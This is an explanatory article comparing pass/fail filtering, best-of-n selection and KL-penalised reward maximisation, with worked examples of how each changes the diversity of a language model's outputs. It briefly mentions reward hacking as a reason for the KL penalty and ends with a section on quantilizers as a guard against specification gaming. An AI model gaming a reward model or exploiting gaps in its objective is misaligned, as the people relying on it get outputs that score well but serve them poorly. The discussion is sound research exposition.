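# Filtering out bad outputs versus selecting the highest-reward output: effects on the diversity of language models

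## What are filtering, reward-maximising selection and output diversity?

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible reply, and a sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The base distribution is this set of probabilities before any filtering, selection or further training. Developers can improve the replies in two broad ways. Negative filtering removes replies that fail some test and does not choose among the rest. Reward-maximising selection scores the replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, or trains the model towards it. Both can raise the average quality of the replies users receive, but they differ in how they affect the variety of replies that were already good enough.

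Take the prompt "Write a Python function that adds up the even numbers in a list", and suppose that a model answers it ten times, with these results:

| Approach | Answers out of ten | Unit tests | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with a running total | 4 | pass | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| One-line comprehension | 2 | pass | 0.90 and 0.93 |
| Recursion | 1 | pass | 0.41 |
| Wrong result | 3 | fail | 0.35 to 0.62 |

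A filter runs the unit tests (short programs that compare the function's results with known correct ones) and returns any one of the seven answers that pass. The share that passes, here 0.7, is the acceptance rate, Z. Over many repetitions, the user gets loops, comprehensions and recursions in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, the same ratio in which the model produced them.

A maximiser returns the comprehension that scored 0.93. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 10. If the table reflects the model's true probabilities and comprehensions always outscore everything else, the user gets a comprehension whenever a new batch of ten contains at least one, which happens 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and almost never gets a recursive function. The recursive function was correct, but it scored lower than two of the wrong answers.

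The pass marks in the table come from a verifier, a check such as a unit test, answer key or proof checker that returns only pass or fail. The scores come from a reward model, a second neural network that grades each output and is usually trained on pairs of outputs that people have compared. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answered questions using a web browser, a one-point lead in reward meant that a human would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

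A graded score can also serve as a pass/fail test if it is given a threshold. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes flagging unsafe responses with a threshold of 0.15 on a safety reward model's score. On Meta's test set, 89% of the flagged responses were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. Verifiers also make errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) model these errors with two separate rates, one for rejecting correct answers and one for accepting incorrect ones.

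The way an answer is chosen can matter a great deal, even when the candidates are the same. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had the model Codex-S write 100 solutions to each of 164 programming problems. Choosing a solution that passed the unit tests solved 77.5% of the problems, while choosing the one with the highest average log-probability under the model solved 44.5%. A single attempt solved 37.7%.

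### At sampling time and in training

Developers can apply either procedure when the model is answering, which leaves its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. A filter used at this stage draws an answer, checks it, and draws again if the check fails. *WebGPT* used best-of-n selection, drawing 4, 16 or 64 answers and returning the one that the reward model ranked highest. This required no further training but more computation for every question. The effect ends when the developer switches the procedure off. Training instead changes the weights, and the change carries over to prompts for which nobody scored an answer.

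Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest form of such training. The developer collects example answers and raises the probability the model assigns to each one, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the examples are the model's own outputs that passed a check. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the version for mathematics, in which the developer samples several solutions to each question and trains only on those with the correct final answer.

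Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts by fitting a reward model to human comparisons of answers. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that score well. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far its output distribution has moved. *Llama 2* gives two reasons for the penalty, neither of them about diversity: it stabilises training, and it limits reward hacking, where answers earn high scores from the reward model but low ones from people.

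Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps this training setup but replaces the reward model with a verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name. Its reward is a fixed number if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. RLVR combines the pass/fail check used in filtering with the objective of maximising reward, and the reward alone does not preserve the correct answers' original proportions.

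### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

Rejection sampling is a statistical method for drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. It draws samples from an easier distribution and accepts each one with a probability proportional to the ratio of its probability under the target distribution to its probability under the easier one. The accepted samples follow the target distribution exactly. Negative filtering, which accepts every acceptable output and rejects the rest, is the simplest case.

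In the RLHF literature, "rejection sampling" often means best-of-n. *WebGPT* lists "rejection sampling (best-of-n)" as one of its methods, and "Rejection Sampling fine-tuning" in *Llama 2* means sampling several answers, keeping the one with the highest reward and training on it. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on DeepSeek's reasoning model, uses the term for a pass/fail filter that kept only correct responses and yielded about 600,000 training examples. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, so readers often have to work out from the details which procedure a developer used.

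*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly how the two meanings of rejection sampling are connected. Its algorithm uses rejection sampling in the statistician's sense to target the distribution that RLHF with a KL penalty would ideally reach. It accepts an output of reward r with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the remaining candidates and β sets how strongly the penalty counts against the reward. When β is very large, the algorithm accepts nearly every output. As β approaches zero, it accepts only the highest-reward output, which is best-of-n selection.

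Liu and colleagues set β to 0.5 by default in their experiments. At that value, and with the scores in the table above, the algorithm would always accept the highest-scoring comprehension and would accept a loop that scored 0.71 about 64% of the time. With β at 0.05, it would accept that loop about 1% of the time. Even at 0.5, the algorithm changes the proportions among correct answers, which a pass/fail filter leaves unchanged.

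### Measures of diversity

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible outputs. In bits, it is

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y),$$

which is zero when one output is certain. In the Python example, the filter's distribution over the three correct approaches has an entropy of 1.38 bits, not far below the 1.58 bits of an even three-way split. The maximiser's has about 0.49. These figures depend on treating each approach as one outcome. Entropy over whole texts would also count changes of variable name as variety, and it is highest of all for random gibberish.

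Other measures need only a batch of sampled texts. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) by the total number of n-grams. Self-BLEU measures how much each answer's n-grams overlap with those of the other answers. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) reports one minus this value as its diversity score. Both measure wording rather than meaning, so two paraphrases of one idea look diverse. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in code, where programs that behaved differently from a reference solution often overlapped with it more than programs that behaved identically did.

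Embedding measures are meant to capture meaning more closely. A neural network turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the diversity score is the average distance between those lists. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that developers typically train such networks on human writing and then apply them to machine output, which can look quite different. In their tests on open-ended programming tasks, an untuned Llama 3.1 model scored as the most diverse of its family on an embedding measure, although very few of its programs ran properly.

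Counting distinct answers avoids this problem but needs a rule for when two answers are the same. Shypula and colleagues sampled 32 programs for each of 108 tasks and treated two programs as equivalent if they gave identical outputs on every test input. That rule suits tasks that leave the program's purpose open. In the Python example, it would find only one distinct correct answer, because the loop, comprehension and recursion all return the same sums. A teacher who wanted to show different techniques would count three. Counting distinct answers is a practical way to measure mode coverage, the number of distinct kinds of acceptable answer that a model still produces with appreciable probability. However, a simple count ignores frequency, so an approach that the model produces once in a thousand samples, if it appears at all, counts as much as one that it produces half the time.

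For tasks with a verifier the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing k answers once and looking for a success gives an estimate that swings widely from batch to batch. Chen and colleagues instead drew n answers to each problem (200 in their experiments), counted the c correct ones, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

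averaged over all problems. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Suppose that two of ten answers are correct and k is three. Ten answers make 120 different groups of three, and 56 of these contain neither correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. It is tempting to take the observed success rate of 20% and compute 1 − 0.8³, which gives 49%, but this shortcut is biased and comes out too low on average.

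Diversity matters indirectly, because extra attempts help only if they differ from the ones that failed. The original Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that flattens the sampling distribution when raised. For one mid-sized model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because with many attempts the added variety outweighs the loss of accuracy in each.

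Pass@k ignores the diversity of correct solutions, as *LUMOS* (2026) notes, so a model that solves every problem by one method scores as well as one that uses five. Guessing can also inflate the score. Eight random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 90% of the time, and *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons for this reason. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that at very large k, the metric reduces to the share of problems on which the model has a nonzero chance of success.

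### Which outputs count

Researchers usually compute all these measures on the answers to each prompt, then average over prompts. The average can hide repetition across prompts. For example, a model might write three different stories for each of a hundred prompts but use the same three plots every time.

Selection can also change which prompts a training set covers. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Selecting the best answer to each prompt gives every prompt one training example, but selecting the five best answers overall gives the third prompt two examples and the fifth none, because even the fifth prompt's best answer scored too low.

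Measured diversity also depends on whether unacceptable outputs count. Suppose one model gives ten different answers, two of them acceptable, while another gives six acceptable answers of three kinds and four identical failures. The first model is more diverse over all outputs. It also repeats itself less among its acceptable answers, since both are distinct, while the second model's six include only three distinct ones. But a user who can discard the failures gets three different acceptable answers from the second model and only two from the first. Shypula and colleagues call this last quantity effective semantic diversity, and on their programming tasks, models trained on human preferences tended to resemble the second model.

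Which measure of diversity to use depends on who needs the variety. Someone searching for a formal proof can run a proof checker over thousands of attempts and needs only one success, so pass@k fits well. Further samples of an idea that has already failed are wasted. The models in *WebGPT* may have had this problem after reinforcement learning. Applying best-of-n after that training brought little improvement over best-of-n alone, and one proposed explanation is that the training had lowered the model's entropy and so reduced its exploration.

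Creative writers want many good answers that differ in substance, both for the same prompt and from one prompt to another. Mode collapse is the concentration of outputs on one or a few kinds of answer. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an informal, undated page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, suggests that it is easy to overlook because it shows only over a whole body of text, while a casual user sees one polished reply. Developers who generate synthetic training data also need varied outputs, since a duplicate of an example they already have adds little.

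Representing differing views is more demanding, because a model that simulates public opinion on a tax has to produce the main positions in roughly the right shares. Checking those shares requires a survey to compare against, since entropy and the number of distinct answers don't measure them. If a filter removes replies because they are abusive and not because of the views they express, the remaining views keep the proportions they had in the base distribution, though those may already have been wrong.

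## What does each procedure do to the output distribution?

Filtering, best-of-n sampling and reward maximisation with a KL penalty all multiply each output's base probability by some factor. A filter uses the same factor for every acceptable output. The other two use a larger factor for outputs that score higher, which changes the relative probabilities of the acceptable outputs.

Suppose a model answers a prompt with one of five types of answer. Types A to D are acceptable, and type H is harmful. For simplicity, the reward model gives all answers of the same type the same score.

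| Answer type | Base probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| H (harmful) | 0.10 | 0 |

From here on, "log" means the natural logarithm, so entropy is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The base distribution in the table has an entropy of 1.46 nats.

### The filtered target

Let p(y) be the base probability of output y, and let v(y) be 1 if y passes the filter and 0 if it fails. In this notation, the acceptance rate is

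$$Z = \sum_y p(y)\,v(y).$$

A filter that redraws after each failure can return an acceptable output y on the first draw, with probability p(y), or on the second draw after one failure, with probability (1 − Z)p(y), and so on. Adding these up gives the filtered target, g:

$$g(y) = p(y)\,v(y)\left[1 + (1-Z) + (1-Z)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{p(y)\,v(y)}{Z}.$$

In the example Z is 0.9, so the filter needs 1/0.9, or about 1.1, draws on average. It returns A with probability 0.444, B with 0.278, C with 0.167 and D with 0.111, and it never returns H. Because Z divides every acceptable output's probability, it cancels out of any ratio between two of them:

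$$\frac{g(y')}{g(y)} = \frac{p(y')}{p(y)}.$$

If A and B are both acceptable outputs and A was 1.6 times as likely as B before filtering, A is still 1.6 times as likely afterwards. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) concludes from this that the filter does not distort the model's knowledge about acceptable outputs.

The filtered target is also the smallest change to the base distribution that removes every unacceptable output. "Smallest" here refers to the KL divergence of the new distribution q from the base:

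$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

For the filtered target, the ratio g(y)/p(y) is 1/Z for every output that g can produce, so the divergence is simply −log Z. In the example this is 0.105 nats. Now take any other distribution q that never produces an unacceptable output. Wherever q is positive, p(y) equals Z·g(y), and substituting this into the definition gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,g) - \log Z.$$

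KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the total reaches its minimum, −log Z, only when q is the filtered target. Kim and colleagues prove the result this way.

Other distributions that exclude H can lie further from the base than the filtered one. Always answering B gives a divergence of 1.39 nats. Splitting the probability evenly among A, B, C and D gives 0.24, more than double the filter's divergence, although this split is more diverse than the filtered distribution. The theorem establishes that filtering disturbs the original proportions least, but those proportions need not be diverse. It also holds only for the divergence taken in this direction. In the other direction, from base to result, the divergence is infinite for every distribution that excludes H, because the base gives H some probability.

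### Filtering whole outputs and filtering tokens

The derivation assumes that the filter judges complete outputs, which can require many draws. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 1% of draws pass in many tasks that require strictly structured output, so each usable answer takes more than a hundred draws on average. A common shortcut is to remove any token that would break the rule at each step of generation and rescale the probabilities of the others. Every output then passes, but the distribution is no longer the filtered target.

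Token blocking acts too late to change how a reply begins. Kim and colleagues consider a rule against the word "malaria" and a reply that begins "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of". A filter on whole outputs makes this opening rarer, since most replies that start this way mention malaria and are removed. Token blocking leaves the opening as common as before and forces the model to end the sentence another way. Suppose half of all replies start this way, 80% of those mention malaria, and no other replies do. One in six replies that pass a whole-output filter then has this opening, compared with one in two under token blocking.

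Parys and colleagues reduce how many outputs filtering rejects without introducing this distortion. Their algorithm records each beginning that it finds cannot lead to an acceptable output, removes that beginning's probability from later draws and rescales the remaining probabilities proportionally. They prove that the accepted outputs follow the filtered target distribution exactly. In tests on generating input files for finding software bugs, an older exact method that learned only from the failures it had drawn still rejected over 99% of outputs after 1,000 samples in some cases. The new algorithm lowered the rejection rate to 70–95% after 100 samples. Its outputs were also more diverse than those from token blocking.

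### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n independent draws, so its distribution follows from the distribution of a maximum. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n of them do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. It scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. If no two outputs have the same score, the probability of returning y is the difference:

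$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula. In the example, the outputs from lowest to highest score are H, A, C, D and B, with cumulative probabilities of 0.10, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 1. With four draws, the probability of returning D is 0.75⁴ − 0.65⁴ ≈ 0.138, and the probability of returning B is 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.684.

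| | Base | Filtered | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.062 | <0.001 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.278 | 0.684 | 0.990 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.116 | 0.001 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.138 | 0.009 |
| H | 0.100 | 0 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Average reward | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.46 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| KL from base (nats) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 1.34 |

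Best-of-4 returns H only once in 10,000 times, so increasing to 16 draws barely improves safety. It mainly replaces acceptable answers with B. Best-of-16 returns A, the model's most common reply and an acceptable one, only when none of the 16 draws scores above it, which happens about once in 65,000 batches. D is more common at n = 4 than in the base distribution, because a batch of 4 often contains no B, but it nearly disappears at n = 16.

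Best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by a factor that depends on the output's rank. For an output that is individually rare, as most long texts are, the factor is close to nF(y)ⁿ⁻¹. An output near the top becomes almost n times as likely, and no output can become more than n times as likely. An output in the middle of the ranking, with F(y) = 0.5, becomes half as likely when n is 4 and about 1/2,000 as likely when n is 16.

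In practice, best-of-n also narrows the distribution within each type of answer. The example treats all B answers as equal, but a reward model would normally score some wordings of B above others, and best-of-n would favour those wordings.

### How far best-of-n moves from the base

When scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, a simple formula gives the KL divergence. Replace each output's score by its percentile u, the share of the base distribution that scores below it. Under the base distribution u is uniform between 0 and 1. The maximum of n draws is below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, and

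$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,p) = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The divergence grows slowly, from 0.64 nats at n = 4 to 1.84 at n = 16 and 3.62 at n = 100.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is only an upper bound when the model has a finite set of possible outputs, although several earlier papers had treated it as exact for language models. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, the probability that best-of-n returns the better output approaches 1 and the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

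The difference arises because a single output can take up a wide band of percentiles. In the example, B covers everything from 0.75 to 1. With continuous scores, best-of-n would favour outputs at the top of that band over those at the bottom, but here the whole band is one answer, so it contains no higher-scoring output to favour. The true divergences are 0.59 and 1.34 nats, below the formula's 0.64 and 1.84. They can never exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats, which is the divergence of always answering B.

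For long texts the formula's error is usually small. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's single most likely output. If that probability is one in a million and n is 16, the error is below 0.0005 nats. But when they tested Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts whose answers vary little, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at around 20 draws.

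For distributions that satisfy the filter's constraint, the earlier equation splits the divergence into −log Z, the part needed to remove unacceptable outputs, and KL(q‖g), the part that comes from reweighting the acceptable ones. Best-of-4 hardly ever returns H, so the equation applies to it almost exactly. About 0.11 of its 0.59 nats come from removing H, and the other 0.48 come from preferring some acceptable answers to others.

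### Reward maximisation with a KL penalty

RLHF with a KL penalty has an ideal solution that one can write down, although training may not reach it. For each prompt, the aim is to find the distribution q that maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the whole expression into

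$$-\beta\sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

Dividing p(y)exp(r(y)/β) by its sum over all outputs, Z_β, turns it into a probability distribution, p_β. The objective is then β log Z_β − β KL(q‖p_β). Only the second term depends on q, and it is best when q equals p_β:

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same solution with a Lagrange multiplier and describes it as preserving the base model "while exponentially tilting it by the reward". How much survives the tilting depends on β and on the differences in reward. For two outputs, the odds become

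$$\frac{p_\beta(y')}{p_\beta(y)} = \frac{p(y')}{p(y)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y')-r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Outputs with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. B's reward is 0.3 higher than A's, so the odds of B against A rise by a factor of 1.8 at β = 0.5 and by a factor of 12 at β = 0.12.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.12 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.328 | 0.093 | <0.001 |
| B | 0.374 | 0.705 | 0.997 |
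| C | 0.150 | 0.080 | <0.001 |
| D | 0.122 | 0.123 | 0.003 |
| H | 0.025 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Average reward | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.37 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| KL from base (nats) | 0.08 | 0.57 | 1.37 |

At β = 0.5 the solution is closer to the base than the filtered target is (0.08 nats against 0.11) and has a higher average reward. But it is a poor substitute for the filter if the concern is harmful answers, because about one answer in 40 is still harmful. It also makes B more common than A, so a small KL divergence from the base does not show that a procedure has preserved the relative frequencies of the acceptable answers.

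The exponential is never zero, so this solution gives some probability to every output the base model can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on training models that check reasoning step by step, concludes from this that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. This is true only if mode collapse means that some outputs become impossible. At β = 0.02, all five answers remain possible, but B has 99.7% of the probability, so a user would typically have to ask hundreds of times to see another answer.

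### Rank and size of the reward

The column for β = 0.12 looks much like best-of-4, and both have an average reward of 0.84. The two procedures also agree at their extremes. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that n = 1 and a very large β both give the base distribution, while a very large n and a β near zero both leave only the highest-scoring output.

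Between those extremes, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, as Amini and colleagues note, while the KL-regularised solution depends on the size of each gap. If B's reward in the example fell from 0.9 to 0.81, B would still rank first and best-of-4 would still return it 68% of the time. Under the KL-regularised solution with β = 0.12, B's share would drop from 70% to 53%. Best-of-n therefore narrows the output distribution as much when the reward model separates acceptable answers by tiny, perhaps meaningless, margins as when it separates them by large ones.

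The ranking of outputs can also be a poor guide to how much their rewards differ. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Only the last has a high reward, but best-of-4 adds the most probability to the middle one, raising it to 0.50. Best-of-4 reaches an average reward of 0.24 at a divergence of 0.42 nats, while the KL-regularised solution reaches the same average at 0.21 nats. The paper's method draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where λ plays the role of β. As n grows, its distribution converges on the KL-regularised solution. As λ approaches zero with n fixed, it becomes ordinary best-of-n.

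Developers often compare such methods by win rate, the probability that a method's answer outscores a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. In the five-answer example, the filter's win rate is 55% and best-of-4's is 78%. Beirami and colleagues prove that the maximum for n draws is n/(n + 1), which is 80% for four draws. They also find that best-of-n has a higher win rate for a given KL divergence than redrawing until the score passes a threshold. Replacing an acceptable A with a B raises the win rate, which is reasonable if the reward reflects a real difference in quality, but win rate doesn't measure the lost variety.

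### Pass/fail scores

Best-of-n behaves quite differently if the score is only pass or fail and the program breaks ties at random. Give A, B, C and D a score of 1 and H a score of 0. A batch of n draws contains at least one passing answer with probability 1 − (1 − Z)ⁿ. Each passing answer in the batch is an independent draw from the filtered target, and a random choice among such draws follows the filtered target too. So for any acceptable output,

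$$\pi_n(y) = \left[1-(1-Z)^n\right]\frac{p(y)}{Z}.$$

The bracket is the same for every acceptable output, so it cancels from the odds. With four draws it is 0.9999, and the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.444, 0.278, 0.167 and 0.111, the same as with the filter. Increasing n to 16 or 1,000 changes only the tiny chance of returning H. Ordinary best-of-n therefore narrows the output because it ranks acceptable answers against one another, not because it takes many draws.

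The same reasoning applies to scores with more than two levels. Breaking ties at random preserves the relative odds of outputs with the same score and changes only the odds between outputs with different scores. A coarse three-point scale therefore narrows the distribution less than a reward model that gives each text its own score.

The equivalence has two limits. First, when acceptable answers are rare, best-of-n often has none to choose from. If Z is 0.01, a batch of 16 contains no passing answer 85% of the time, and best-of-n then returns a failing answer, while a filter would keep drawing. Second, best-of-n must break ties without regard to content. Returning the first passing answer is fine, because the order of the draws is random. If a program instead returned the passing answer with the highest probability under the model, it would be ranking answers again, and with 16 draws it would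 return A 99.97% of the time.

A pass/fail reward has a similar effect on the KL-regularised solution. Every passing output gets the factor exp(1/β) and every failing one gets 1, which gives

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z+(1-Z)\,e^{-1/\beta}}$$

for the outputs that pass. Here, too, the factor is common to all of them. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that this distribution converges on the filtered target as β approaches zero. In the example, H keeps a probability of 1.5% at β = 0.5 and 0.07% at β = 0.2, and the ratios among the other four never move. Under the graded rewards, lowering β drove everything towards B.

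The solution changes discontinuously at β = 0, a setting that some developers use. Without any penalty, every distribution over passing answers earns the full reward of 1, so always answering B is as good a solution as the filtered target. Which one a model ends up near depends on the training algorithm.

### When a filter raises entropy, and when it leaves it low

In the example, filtering lowered the entropy from 1.46 to 1.26 nats simply because there was one answer fewer. It can also have the opposite effect. The entropy of the base distribution splits into three parts:

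$$H(p) = h(Z) + Z\,H(g) + (1-Z)\,H(b).$$

Here h(Z) is the entropy of the pass/fail split, H(g) is the entropy of the filtered target, and H(b) is the entropy among the unacceptable outputs. When Z = 0.9 and there is only one harmful answer, the parts are 0.33, 1.13 and 0.

If H instead takes up 90% of the base distribution, and A, B, C and D keep their old proportions within the remaining 10%, the base entropy is only 0.45 nats, because the model nearly always gives the same harmful answer. The filtered target is unchanged, so filtering now raises the entropy from 0.45 to 1.26 nats. In this example, filtering increases the entropy whenever H has more than about 55% of the probability. But a high failure rate alone does not guarantee an increase. If the failures are thousands of different malformed programs, H(b) is large, and removing them lowers the total entropy without removing any acceptable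 variety.

A filter also cannot correct a base distribution that is already lopsided. Suppose the base probabilities are 0.85 for A, 0.04 for B, 0.008 for C, 0.002 for D and 0.10 for H. The filter removes H and returns A 94% of the time, with an entropy of 0.25 nats. Best-of-16, with the original graded rewards, returns A 44% of the time, B 48%, C 6% and D 2%. Its entropy is 0.96 nats, nearly four times the filter's, because the rewards happen to rank A below B, C and D. The gain depends on choosing the right n, since best-of-100 returns B 98% of the time.

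## When does a filter become as narrowing as best-of-n?

A filter reduces the variety of acceptable outputs when it rejects some of them. An accurate verifier never does this, but a filter that applies a threshold to a graded score can. A low threshold removes only harmful or broken outputs. If the threshold is high enough to reject acceptable outputs too, the filter selects for quality, much as best-of-n does.

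In the five-answer example, types A, B, C and D have rewards of 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and the harmful type H has a reward of 0.

| Lowest reward accepted | Share that passes | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.444 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 1.26 | 0.11 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
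| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Best-of-4, for comparison | – | 0.062 | 0.684 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

A threshold of 0.65 removes A, the most common acceptable answer, which best-of-4 still returns 6% of the time. At 0.85 the filter returns only B, making it narrower than best-of-16, which returns B 99% of the time. The answers that pass still keep their original proportions, so B is 2.5 times as common as D in every threshold row that contains both.

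A fixed threshold can also remove a much larger share of the answers on one prompt than on another. A threshold of 0.85 passes a quarter of the answers here, but it might pass only one in a thousand on a harder prompt. Keeping the top quarter of the answers to each prompt avoids this problem, but it lets bad answers through when all of them are bad.

### The same strictness, a larger divergence

If scores are continuous and a filter keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, its acceptance rate is q and its KL divergence from the base is log(1/q). The average percentile of its outputs is 1 − q/2, the midpoint of the range it keeps. For best-of-n, the average percentile is n/(n + 1), and the divergence follows the formula in the previous section.

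| Procedure | KL from base (nats) | Average score percentile | Largest increase in any output's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 4 times |
| Top quarter | 1.39 | 0.875 | 4 times |
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 10 times |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 16 times |
| Best-of-100 | 3.62 | 0.990 | 100 times |
| Top 1% | 4.61 | 0.995 | 100 times |

Keeping one output in four therefore affects diversity differently under the two procedures. A filter that passes only the top quarter of outputs keeps drawing until it finds one. Best-of-4 stops after four draws, and 32% of the time (0.75⁴) none of them is in the top quarter, so it returns a lower-ranked output. As a result, the filter's divergence from the base model is more than twice that of best-of-4, and best-of-n needs about ten draws to match it. Matching a filter that passes 1% of outputs takes about 270 draws.

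The divergence does not measure how much useful variety the filter has removed. If 99% of a model's programs fail their unit tests, a filter that keeps only those that pass has a divergence of 4.6 nats, but it preserves the relative proportions of all the working programs. If 90% of the programs work and the filter keeps only the top 1% by score, the divergence is again 4.6 nats. Removing broken programs accounts for only 0.1 nats of that, and discarding 89 of every 90 working programs accounts for the other 4.5.

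### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the top-fraction rule for AI agents that pursue an imperfect measure of what their operators want. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary of her paper, defines a quantilizer as an agent that takes a random action from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The base might be the actions a human would be likely to take. With q = 1 the agent imitates the base, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

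The rule comes with a bound on harm. Let c(y) be the harm from output y, which the score may miss entirely, and let Q(y) be the quantilizer's probability of producing y. Since Q(y) is never more than p(y)/q,

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y p(y)\,c(y).$$

A quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q of a base model's outputs has an expected harm at most 1/q times that of the base model. If one base output in 10,000 causes a certain harm, at most one in 100 does when the quantilizer draws from the top 1%.

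Best-of-n obeys the same bound with n in place of 1/q, because it makes no output more than n times as likely. Best-of-4 and a top-quarter quantilizer can therefore each raise expected harm by a factor of up to four, but the quantilizer has the higher average percentile, 0.875 against 0.80. MIRI reports that Taylor proved quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm. Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n wins more often at a given KL divergence. These results are compatible because KL divergence averages the change over all outputs, while the harm bound depends on the largest change to any one output.

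The proof requires that c(y) is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this condition as an upper limit on the part of the true reward that the score omits. Without that limit, a few base outputs with large hidden benefits could offset others with large hidden harms, making the base look harmless on average. A quantilizer might then keep the harmful outputs and drop the beneficial ones. Carey proves that when the omitted part has a lower limit but no upper limit, either imitating the base or maximising the score gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

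The bound also applies to each output separately. If an agent draws two outputs independently, each from its own top eighth, some pairs become 64 times as likely as under the base. This matters if the harm comes from a combination, such as two pieces of code that are safe individually but not together. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the known weaknesses of quantilizers.

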